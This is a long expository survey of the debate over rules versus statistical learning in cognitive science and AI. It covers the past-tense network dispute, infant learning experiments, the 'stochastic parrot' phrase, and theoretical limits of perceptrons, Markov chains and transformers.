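"Implementational connectionism" holds that networks are the machinery on which rules run. The rules would be as real as a computer program, which exactly describes what a computer does even though the computer is made of circuits. The network would belong to the bottom of Marr's levels and the rules to the middle one.

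"Eliminative connectionism" holds that networks replace rules. On this view, a rule is at best a rough summary of the network's behaviour, and no set of units or sequence of steps in the network corresponds to it. Rumelhart and McClelland presented their model in roughly this way.

"Revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism" holds that the mind processes symbols, but that studying networks may show these symbols to be quite different from the ones linguists expected. Pinker and Prince thought the past-tense model mostly belonged in this category, whatever its makers said, because one could write its theory as a list of instructions for replacing some feature triples with others.

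To tell whether a network implements a rule or replaces it, they proposed asking why the network has the structure it has. The rule is only a by-product if the structure follows from general facts about units and learning, but it explains the network if the designers had to consult it to decide how to build the network. The blurring, for example, changed the features of neighbouring sounds but never those of the middle one, for a reason that came from the study of speech sounds, not of networks.

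The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad challenged them on an electronic mailing list in September 1988. Two networks had failed so far, and Harnad asked "how many tries is that?" He was agnostic about the future of connectionism, but thought the regular past tense looked like an easy problem for a good statistical learner, which would sample many verbs and discover that "-ed" works for most of them.

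In *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)* and a longer letter, Pinker and Prince (1988) answered that they had never called the past tense unlearnable, by networks or otherwise. They were asking how children in fact learn it. They encouraged Harnad to back up the claim about statistical learners, and warned against treating networks as a "miraculous wonder tissue" that can do anything. One of the two failed networks, by Egedi and Sproat, had an extra layer, a better learning method and a different code for sounds, yet it had almost the same strengths and weaknesses as the original. A network could succeed if its designers wired it to do exactly what the rule does. But then the rule would explain why it was wired that way, and "in the most interesting sense such a network *is* a rule".

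Harnad replied, "What if you don't WIRE it up but TRAIN it up?" In his view, the important difference between the two approaches was whether they got their rules "by theft or honest toil". Symbolic theorists usually built rules in, while networks had to learn them from data.

Later networks showed that Harnad was right that a statistical learner could pick up the regular past tense. But in 1988 this was a conjecture, and Pinker and Prince were right to ask for a demonstration. They were also right that learning the past tense somehow is different from learning it as children do. The division between theft and toil was too neat, because the learner Pinker and Prince had sketched also got its rules from examples. Their own test is limited too, because it depends on the designers' reasons for wiring a network in a certain way, which reveal little about a network whose weights come from training.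 Those weights might end up carrying out a rule even though nobody consulted one to set them.

### What infants learn from two minutes of speech

Two experiments in the 1990s tested infants for both kinds of learning. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) played babies two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented three-syllable words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order with no pauses between them. The only clue to where a word ended was how likely one syllable was to follow another. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next syllable. The last syllable could lead to the first syllable of any of the other three words, each with a probability of about 1/3. Afterwards, the babies listened nearly a second longer to sequences that straddled a word boundary than to the words themselves. Babies tend to listen longer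 to what is new to them, so they had apparently picked up these probabilities.

Gary Marcus, who later argued with LeCun about symbols, ran a test with colleagues in which probabilities of that kind could not help (*Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, 1999). For two minutes, some babies heard three-syllable sentences of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The test sentences used all new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 babies attended longer to the unfamiliar form. No baby had heard "wo" followed by "fe" in training, so counts of which syllable follows which could not have separated the two. Marcus and colleagues concluded that the babies had learned something like a rule over variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first". Pinker and Prince had found this ability missing from the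 past-tense network.

Several researchers replied with networks that could do the task. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before. When they then gave it the babies' sentences, it could distinguish the two patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the researchers had supplied the rule themselves, because the training signal came from a rule about sameness. This was close to the argument over theft and toil. But using a rule to produce the training signal doesn't put that rule into the network, which still had to learn weights that worked for new syllables. Babies also come to the experiment with several months of experience, so it isn't obvious that a network should start with none.

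The experiments are compatible, and together they suggest that infants can learn from both probabilities and abstract patterns, within minutes and before they can talk. But the experiments don't show whether the brain has separate mechanisms for each.

### One mechanism or two

By 2002 the defenders of rules had accepted that networks, or something like them, handle part of the past tense. Pinker and Ullman (2002), in *The past and future of the past tense*, argued that people store irregular forms in memory and compute regular ones with a rule that joins the ending to the stem. On this theory the memory for irregular verbs is associative, which is why someone might say "splung" as the past tense of an invented verb "spling". Pinker and Ullman explained that people need no special module for exceptions, because either a stored word or the rule's output can express the past tense.

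McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, defended a single network for both regular and irregular verbs. They derived three predictions from the rule theory: children should acquire the rule suddenly, it should apply to all verbs alike, and brain damage should be able to destroy it separately.

Supporters of the rule had reported that within three months Adam went from never marking regular past tenses to always marking them. McClelland and Patterson noted that the 100 per cent figure rested on eight observations. A reanalysis by James Hoeffner found that marking rose gradually in all three children it covered.

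The rule also did not seem to apply to all verbs alike. English has more than 300 verbs that end in a sound like the "sh" of "rush" or the "f" of "laugh", and all of them are regular. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people rated regular past tenses of invented verbs more highly when the verbs belonged to a reliable group like this one. Meaning also mattered. When Michael Ramscar asked people for the past tense of the invented verb "frink", they tended to choose "frank" if the context suggested drinking and were more likely to choose "frinked" if it suggested blinking.

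The evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. *Words and Rules redux* explains that the theory predicted a double dissociation: damage to memory should mostly affect irregular verbs, and damage to the system that sequences movements should mostly affect regular ones. Ullman and colleagues described a patient who got 69 per cent of irregular past tenses right but only 20 per cent of regular ones, which looks like strong support. But regular past tenses are often harder to pronounce because they end in clusters of consonants, as in "asked". Bird and colleagues studied ten patients who scored 37 per cent on irregular verbs and 20 per cent on regular ones. When the lists were matched for difficulty of pronunciation, the patients scored 26 per cent on irregular verbs and 29 per cent on regular ones. This suggests that the apparent loss of a rule can be a problem with speech sounds, though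 it does not show that this was true of every patient.

McClelland and Patterson also pointed out that most exceptions are partly regular. "Kept" and "said" change the vowel but still end in t or d, and "sang" keeps the consonants of "sing". By their count, 177 of 181 irregular verbs preserve some part of the regular pattern. A single network can use the same connections for "kept" as for "helped", while a theory in which "kept" is stored as a separate word needs another explanation for the resemblance, such as the history of the language.

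McClelland was defending his own programme, but the evidence he and Patterson collected counts against a rule that is acquired suddenly, applies uniformly and uses a separate mechanism. It is much weaker evidence against rules in general. Albright and Hayes explained their own results with a computer model that learned rules from examples and weighted them by reliability. McClelland and Patterson accepted that rules with graded strengths, sensitive to sound and meaning, "could become empirically indistinguishable from a connectionist account". By then the two sides disagreed less about how people behave than about which description of the mechanism was the basic one.

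### The past tense in modern networks

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the problem with the kind of network that engineers were using for translation. One part reads the stem one sound at a time and builds a numerical representation of it. Another part then produces the past tense one sound at a time, with access to the stem at each step. The network therefore doesn't need triples and doesn't confuse "albal" with "albalbal". They trained it on about 4,000 verbs without a sudden change in the mixture. It gave the correct past tense for about 99 per cent of the regular verbs it had not seen, and errors like "membled" were no longer a problem. It regularised most of the unseen irregular verbs, as people might if they had never heard them.

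The result supports Harnad's conjecture. It doesn't quite refute Pinker and Prince's prediction, which concerned a particular type of pattern associator, because the new network was of a different type. It also leaves open their question about people, since a network can be almost perfect at the task and still be a poor model of how people do it. Kirov and Cotterell reported that the network's preferences for invented verbs resembled human ones. But Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, trained the same network many times from different random starting weights and treated each copy as one participant in an experiment. They found that the match with people's answers varied from copy to copy, and that even the combined results matched those answers less well than the older rule-based model of Albright and Hayes did.

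In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied a related question, whether a language model forms new words by rule or by analogy. Both usually predict the same word when a pattern is fully regular, so the researchers chose a part of English that varies, the endings that turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "attentiveness".

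They tested GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, and fitted two simpler models to the words in that text. One extracted rules, following Albright and Hayes, and the other was an analogical model that compared each new word with stored examples. They gave all three systems invented adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive". For the regular endings, both simple models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. For the variable endings, the analogical model predicted them much better. GPT-J was also more confident about words that were frequent in its training text, even regular ones, which a rule that ignores individual words would not explain.

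The comparison is better controlled than most, because the researchers knew what text GPT-J had learned from. But it shows only which simple model GPT-J's choices resemble, not the steps the network takes to reach them. GPT-J also dates from 2021 and is small by current standards. The rule theorists of 2002 would have expected analogy in the variable endings, since they already explained irregular verbs by associative memory. The effect of frequency on regular words is harder to reconcile with the view that GPT-J handles those words with a separate rule.

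## What people have meant by "stochastic parrot" since 2020

The dispute over past tenses stayed mostly among psychologists and linguists, but the contrast has since reached a much larger public through the phrase "stochastic parrot". Four researchers coined the phrase in late 2020 to describe language models. ("Stochastic" means random, but with some outcomes more likely than others.) People now apply it to AI in general and use it to make several different claims.

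### The 2021 definition

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models were becoming too big. Much of the paper concerns the energy these models use, the prejudices in the web text used to train them, and the harm their output might do. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage on why people find that output meaningful. The passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

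Bender and colleagues began their argument for this definition with ordinary conversation, in which speakers have something they want to convey and form some idea of what their listeners know and think. Readers also form an idea of an author they have never met, and try to work out what that person meant. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate and without a model of the world or the reader, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". On their account, any coherence the text seems to have comes from the reader. In a footnote, they considered systems that steer a model towards a certain style or topic. They denied that this amounts to an intention to communicate, and suggested asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

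Earlier in the paper, Bender and colleagues made the stronger claim that when language models do well on tests of language understanding, "no actual language understanding is taking place". They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings but the training data contain only the forms, a point Bender and Alexander Koller had made in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. They also cited experiments showing that models relied on misleading cues in the test questions.

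*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test of this kind. Google's model BERT was given an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the rights of a citizen for life. BERT had to choose the statement that fitted the argument, either "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". It did nearly as well as people on such questions. But one research group found that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they altered the questions so that these cues no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about chance. This is good evidence that BERT had not understood the arguments. But a different model might pass the altered test, so the general claim that no language model could understand them depends on the theoretical reason.

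Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, later said that the passage about parrots had felt like "thin ice" when she and her co-authors wrote it. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview from October 2024, she explained that in 2020 most people used language models as parts of larger systems rather than to write text. In a speech recogniser, for example, the information still came from the person speaking. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 could already write whole passages, and the researchers worried about what would happen if people took such text for the words of someone accountable for it.

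### From a definition to a verdict

The paper was famous before it was published. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes a December 2020 MIT Technology Review article headlined "We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Google reportedly dismissed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", because of the paper's criticisms. By the time the interview with Bender came out, the paper had more than 8,000 citations, and the American Dialect Society had chosen "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT".

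The phrase changed in wider use. A blog post, *Is AI a stochastic parrot?* (2026), treats it as common wisdom that AI lacks real intelligence and is "just a 'stochastic parrot'". The 2021 definition was about language models rather than AI in general, and did not contain the word "just". Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* used the parrot to name one side of a public debate. Bender argued that side against Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (2026), the science writer John Horgan refers to Bender's "stochastic-parrot argument" and summarises it as the view that language models understand language no more than parrots do.

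Other critics have offered similar labels. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for artificial intelligence. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* says that most current AI products do model the statistics of large datasets, but that the methods dominant from the 1960s to the 1980s had no basis in statistics. It also quotes Judea Pearl's complaint that current systems are "just fitting a curve to data". Pearl won a Turing Award for bringing probability into AI, so he can hardly have objected to probability itself. His contrast is between two kinds of statistical system. In his networks, human experts decided which facts bear on which others, so the system could justify an answer by pointing to those links. A neural network's weights have no such labels.

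The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued in late 2025 that the parrot idea had become "the baseline across much of the left-intellectual landscape", and that it had led people there to treat questions about AI's abilities as settled. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic of the AI industry, replied in an essay on "stochastic flocks" and defended the reply in *On Flocks* (2026). He argued that serious criticism of AI never depended on the systems being useless. Someone can find a coding program useful and still object to its environmental impact or the hidden labour behind it. Salvaggio is right that such objections don't depend on what the systems can do, and the 2021 paper raised the environmental one. But he also told an audience in Berkeley that the parrot description was not a criticism of what the systems could do. That fits less well with the paper, which denied that they understood any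 language.

### What the authors say about it now

Bender told her interviewers that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better guide to the metaphor than the bird, which surely has some inner life. "Stochastic" is there because the output is usually not a word-for-word copy. She complained that people who identify with AI had taken the phrase as an insult and then begun using it against others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", which Bender thought belittled humans to make the machines look better. She argued that the phrase is not an insult when applied to a language model, "because it's just a description".

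Bender was still defending the metaphor in 2026. When Salvaggio wrote on social media that he was moving away from it, partly because people stopped listening as soon as they heard it, she answered that its becoming "such a shibboleth" was "not unrelated to misogyny". *On Flocks* records the exchange, and Salvaggio agreed with her on that point. She also objects to the word "AI" in the popular phrase "AI is a stochastic parrot". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it does not.

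Margaret Mitchell rejects the sentence for a different reason. In a March 2026 post saying that AI is not a stochastic parrot, she distinguished a language model from an AI system that contains one along with other programs. The phrase was meant for the model. Salvaggio's (2026) close reading of the 2021 passage, in *🎯🦜*, gives an example of why the distinction might matter. A language model alone can't determine whether a particular train has left, but a system with access to live data about the train can. Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, because the data reach the model as more text. However, a passenger who reads a departure board also learns about the train from text, so receiving information as text doesn't by itself show that a system has no connection with the train.

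Gebru has emphasised companies' responsibility. After weeks of warnings from AI executives that their own products might be catastrophic, she gave an interview to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). According to its headline, companies should not be able to use "models out of control" as an excuse to escape liability.

### Several claims under one name

The 2021 paper and its authors' later remarks contain at least five claims, which a person could accept or reject separately:

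| Claim | What could count against it |
|---|---|
| The model only recombines sequences from its training data | Correct answers that recombination could not produce, or a more general procedure in its weights |
| Its success on tests depends on misleading cues | Equal success after researchers remove the cues |
| It has no model of the world | Something inside the network that does the work of such a model, if critics say in advance what would qualify |
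| It has no intentions or inner life | Hard to say without an agreed account of what these are |
| Nobody is accountable for what it writes | A law or a contract that makes someone accountable |

Evidence about the model bears directly on the first three claims, but no test of a model could refute the claim about accountability, because that claim concerns institutions. A company could accept liability for everything its chatbot writes without changing the model's weights.

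Because one phrase covers all these claims, critics can agree on it even if they would disagree once they spelled out what they meant. Salvaggio, for example, uses it to mean that the systems produce fluent text "with no informed intention and operate without accountability", which could be true of a model that solves hard problems. Someone who uses it to mean that models can't reason would have to give up the claim if a model did. The ambiguity also makes it easy for a critic who loses the argument about reasoning to switch to the one about intention, perhaps without noticing.

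Bender's own account is more unified than this suggests. In the 2024 interview she derives nearly everything from one idea, that language models are trained on form and therefore produce only form. But she also says that the phrase means the model has no inner life, and that when its output happens to be true, "that's by chance". The second of these claims doesn't follow from the first. A pocket calculator has no inner life and intends nothing, but its sums are not right by chance. If a language model reliably gave correct answers, including to new questions, something would have to explain its reliability, whether or not the model meant anything by its answers.

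It is also unclear how much the phrase rules out if it is only a description. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* (Tech Policy Press, January 2026), Bender and Nanna Inie argue that "even the most flawless execution" of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. A critic may define intelligence this way, and success at a task does not prove that a system has a mind. But a description that no performance could contradict gives no reason to expect the system to fail at anything. People who use the phrase to predict that AI will soon reach its limits need one of the testable claims.

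### Training by reward

The 2021 argument relied on how engineers trained large language models (LLMs) at the time. In *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, Stephanie Chan (2025) argues that the description should change because the training has changed. The two main parts of training are now prediction and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a program adjusts the model's weights according to a reward. Chan gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which used half of its training computation for reinforcement learning.

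Suppose a model writes eight solutions to an equation and a checking program accepts two. Training then makes the steps in those two more probable and the steps in the other six less probable. None of the eight solutions need have appeared in human-written text, and after many rounds the model may use sequences of steps that were not in the original data. Chan concludes that such training makes models goal-oriented, leads them to explore new sequences of actions, and gives them some "grounding", or connection between words and the world, because what they write has consequences.

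Training by reward does undermine part of the definition, because the model learns from its own attempts, and from which of them succeeded, as well as from forms that it "observed" in a collection of text. It is less clear whether the model now refers to anything. A reward for solving an equation carries no information about a listener, but ratings by people come closer to providing some. Salvaggio otherwise defends the 2021 passage, but finds it hardest to accept its denial that the text rests on any model of the reader, since a whole industry adjusts these systems to please an imagined reader.

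Chan's other argument would apply even to a model trained only on text. Following work by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, she argues that much of meaning lies in the relations between concepts. "Justice" has a meaning although there is no object to point at, and much of the meaning of "postage stamp" comes from its links to "letter" and "payment". Models trained only on text also recover much of the structure of human colour judgments, such as which colours are close to which. This is evidence against the claim that form carries no information about meaning, but it doesn't show that a model knows what red looks like. Chan grants that current models lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with people, and rejects only the word "just".

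### What researchers believe

Specialists have been as divided as the public debate suggests. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of 480 respondents, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The organisers asked respondents to use their own preferred definition of "understand", so two researchers who expected the same abilities from future models could still give opposite answers.

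For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields, including linguistics and neuroscience. Only 29 per cent regarded the systems of the time as intelligent. This figure isn't comparable with the 51 per cent in the earlier survey, which asked what a text-only model could do in principle rather than about existing systems. The criteria of intelligence that respondents most agreed on were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, all of which researchers can test to some extent. The 16.2 per cent who said that building intelligent systems was a goal of their research were more likely to call current systems intelligent, but we can't tell from the survey whether their goals influenced their judgment or the other way round.

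Melanie Mitchell (not the Mitchell who co-wrote the parrots paper) and Krakauer thought the even split in 2022 reflected a lack of adequate concepts as well as evidence. They compared human understanding to astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's many epicycles to Newton's short causal account of the planets. People seem to look for compact theories like Newton's, which they can build from few examples and apply to new cases. Language models might form such theories too, or they might store correlations on a scale no human could manage. Mitchell and Krakauer warned that a large enough model might use correlations to pass any test of understanding, in which case a high score would not show whether it had formed a theory.

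They also asked whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if they ever gave a machine abilities equivalent to human understanding. The word was apt for BERT because the cues stopped working when researchers changed the questions. It would be much harder to justify for a model whose correlations kept working however the questions changed.

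## Arguments from what a type of machine can compute or learn

If a high score can't show whether a model has formed a theory, one alternative is an argument that doesn't depend on tests. People have offered such arguments since the 1960s. Each starts from a general fact about a type of machine, or about the data it learns from, and concludes that no such machine can do a certain thing. The mathematics is mostly sound, but problems tend to arise when people apply a proof to machines or abilities it doesn't cover.

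### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple learning machine that decides by weighted voting. Minsky and Papert (1969) studied what such machines can compute in *Perceptrons*. In their version, each detector examines an image and gives 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert described this as making decisions "by weighing evidence", which is close to what many people now mean by "statistical".

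A single voting unit can't compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A chapter of university course notes, also called *Perceptrons* (2024), gives the proof with +1 for true and −1 for false. The unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and answers "true" if the result is above zero. Exclusive-or then requires four things:

- both inputs false: −w₁ − w₂ + b < 0
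- both inputs true: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0
- only x₂ true: −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0
- only x₁ true: w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding the two conditions for equal inputs gives 2b < 0, and adding the two for unequal inputs gives 2b > 0. No number b satisfies both, so training cannot find a value that works.

Two more units between the inputs and the output, called a hidden layer, solve the problem. One computes "or" as x₁ + x₂ + 1, and the other computes "and" as x₁ + x₂ − 1. Each passes on +1 if its result is above zero and −1 otherwise. The output unit then computes "or" minus "and" minus 1. If only one input is true, "or" passes on +1 and "and" passes on −1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which counts as true. If both are true, the output is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and if both are false, it is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1.

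Minsky and Papert gave more attention to whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. They drew a long figure in two pieces that becomes connected if either its left end or its right end is altered, but not if both are. Suppose each detector covers only a small region, so that none covers both ends. Altering the left end must raise the total enough to change the answer to yes, and so must altering the right end. Altering both then raises the total by the sum of the two amounts, and the machine wrongly answers yes. The problem has the same structure as exclusive-or. However, detectors that each depend on three points are enough to recognise whether a figure is convex, so it is hard to guess from the look of a task whether a perceptron can do it.

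According to the course notes, the theorem about exclusive-or helped bring on the first "AI winter" of the 1970s, when interest in the field fell. Researchers already knew that networks with hidden layers could express exclusive-or, but they didn't know how to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would prove "sterile". They had not proved this, and it turned out to be wrong. In the mid-1980s, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, described how to train hidden units by sending the error backwards through the network, a method engineers still use.

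Some of Minsky and Papert's other warnings have held up better. Rosenblatt's supporters could prove that a perceptron would eventually find the right weights if any existed. Minsky and Papert replied that a real perceptron has a finite number of possible settings, so trying them all would also find the right weights. The speed of learning is what matters, and they argued that fast learning requires a good deal of suitable structure at the start.

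### The systematicity of thought

In 1988, the year Pinker and Prince criticised the past-tense network, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* against networks as a theory of the mind in general. They started from the observation that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say only one of these, but a native speaker can say both. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals were systematic too. It would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

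Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do. A mind that has the parts and the way of combining them can think both. But in a network where one unit stands for "John loves the girl", there need not be another unit for "the girl loves John". Splitting the thought into smaller features doesn't help if "John as lover" and "John as loved" are separate features with nothing in common.

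They accepted that engineers could build a symbol-processing machine out of network units. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionism. If networks can't explain systematicity, connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with a grammar), connectionism is not an alternative to the language of thought theory. Pinker and Prince would have called the second case implementational connectionism.

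The best-known attempt to escape the dilemma is Paul Smolensky's tensor-product representation, from 1990. It represents each thing in a thought as a list of numbers, and the role that thing plays as another list. Multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second gives a grid that binds the thing to its role. The sum of these grids represents the whole thought.

Here is a small invented example. Let John be (2, 1) and the girl (1, 3), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved be (0.8, −0.6). For "John loves the girl", the two grids and their sum are:

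| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| The girl as loved | 0.8, −0.6 | 2.4, −1.8 |
| Sum | 2, 1 | 3, −1 |

To find the lover, one multiplies each number in a row of the sum by the matching number in the list for that role, then adds the products. The top row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the bottom row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. The answer is (2, 1), which is John. Doing the same with the list for "loved" gives (1, 3), the girl. The method also gives a grid for "the girl loves John", with different numbers, though no single number in either grid stands for John. Any network that works this way can therefore represent both thoughts.

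Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John's list can be recovered from the summed grid but isn't present in it, and so can't cause anything in the way a written symbol can. They also pointed out that one can build a network that is systematic or one that isn't, so being a network doesn't explain why minds are always systematic. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that researchers had made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally still unclear whether any of the proposed networks met the challenge.

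The objection that a network need not be systematic seems to apply to symbols too. A programmer could write a grammar with separate lists of names for subjects and objects, and put "John" only in the list of subjects. The program would still use symbols with parts, but it could represent that John loves the girl and not that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works because they also assume that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same class of phrase. Both theories therefore need something else, perhaps learning or evolution, to explain why minds are systematic.

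The dilemma also matters less when the question is about machines. Psychologists who wanted a rival to the symbolic theory would have failed if their network turned out to implement symbols, but the same discovery about a language model would be a reason to think that it follows real rules.

### Language models as Markov chains

Bertram Højer makes a more recent argument of this type in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Højer treats a language model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The present state is all the text in the model's context window, which holds the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. When the window is full, each new token replaces the oldest one.

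Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that this holds for any model that predicts one token at a time, whatever its architecture. They illustrated it with a model that had two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens. This model had 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states, so they could write out the whole chain as a 14-by-14 table.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024. The number of different full windows is

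50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4,814

while the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store a table with a row for each window, and GPT-2 certainly doesn't. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues compare about 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text with a table of about 10^9,632 entries that are not zero. Almost every row of such a table is for a text that the model never met in training, and the network has to compute that row when it needs it.

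Calling the model a Markov chain doesn't specify how it computes the probabilities for the next token. In the tiny model's training data, each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. A network could store a separate answer for each of the eight full windows, or it could add the digits and check whether the sum was even. Both methods would give the same rows for those windows in the chain's transition matrix.

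Any computer with finite memory is a finite-state machine, and therefore a Markov chain. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory (about 137 billion bits) is a Markov chain with about 10^41,000,000,000 possible states, but people don't generally conclude from this that it isn't following the rules of logic when it checks a proof.

Højer's further premise is that training a language model to match the probabilities in its data doesn't force it to be logical. Højer proposes two measures of how far a model falls short of being logical. One is how much its predictions change when someone rewords a text without changing the text's logic. The other is how far below certainty the model rates a statement that follows from the text by a rule of logic. A perfect reasoner would score zero on both. Højer argues that models don't, and that "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample,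 describes what they do better than "reasoning".

Training does not guarantee logical consistency, but the evidence that models are inconsistent comes from experiments, and the Markov description adds nothing to it. Requiring that rewording make no difference is also a very strict standard. Højer takes it from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose famous experiments showed that people's choices change with the wording, so if any lapse ruled out reasoning, people would not reason either.

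### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Other theorists have studied the transformer itself. To produce each token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2), however long the text is. Each layer processes all positions at once. A transformer can therefore do a lot of work in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps in sequence for each token.

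Suppose someone lines up five different cups and then gives a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A finite-state machine can find the final order for a list of any length by updating the order after each instruction. It needs 120 states, one for each possible order. A transformer that must answer in a single pass probably can't do this. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Each unit, like a perceptron, adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The argument assumes, as theorists widely believe, that tracking five cups is outside this class.

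The limit changes if the transformer can write intermediate text before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. After each instruction it writes down the new order of the cups, and then it only has to apply the next instruction to the order it has just written. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the length n of the input:

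| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with a very small working memory |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, and some things beyond |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

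They proved the positive results by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions under somewhat different assumptions in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They also noted the puzzling experimental finding that written steps help even when the worked examples in the prompt contain mistakes. This is less surprising if part of the benefit comes from having more steps in which to compute.

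Højer cites Merrill and Sabharwal's result but holds that the system is still only a model that predicts likely tokens. That fairly describes its training. But if a token predictor with the right weights and enough room to write can carry out any practical algorithm, calling it a predictor rules out little about what it can compute.

Both the negative and the positive theorems have limits. The negative ones concern whether a fixed network can give the right answer every time as its inputs grow without limit. They don't imply that a particular chatbot will fail with five cups and twenty instructions, because a large enough network can handle any fixed length. The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also assume an idealised transformer whose numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves doubt that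 the largest numbers of steps would be practical.

A transformer that answers in one pass need not be guessing. Liu and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), studied how a network with few layers can do the work of a finite-state machine that takes many steps. To tell whether a light is on after 1,000 presses of its switch, one can follow each press in turn or count the presses and check whether the total is even. The presses can be counted in any order, so a network can count them in parallel. To track cups as they are swapped, one can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 instructions take ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

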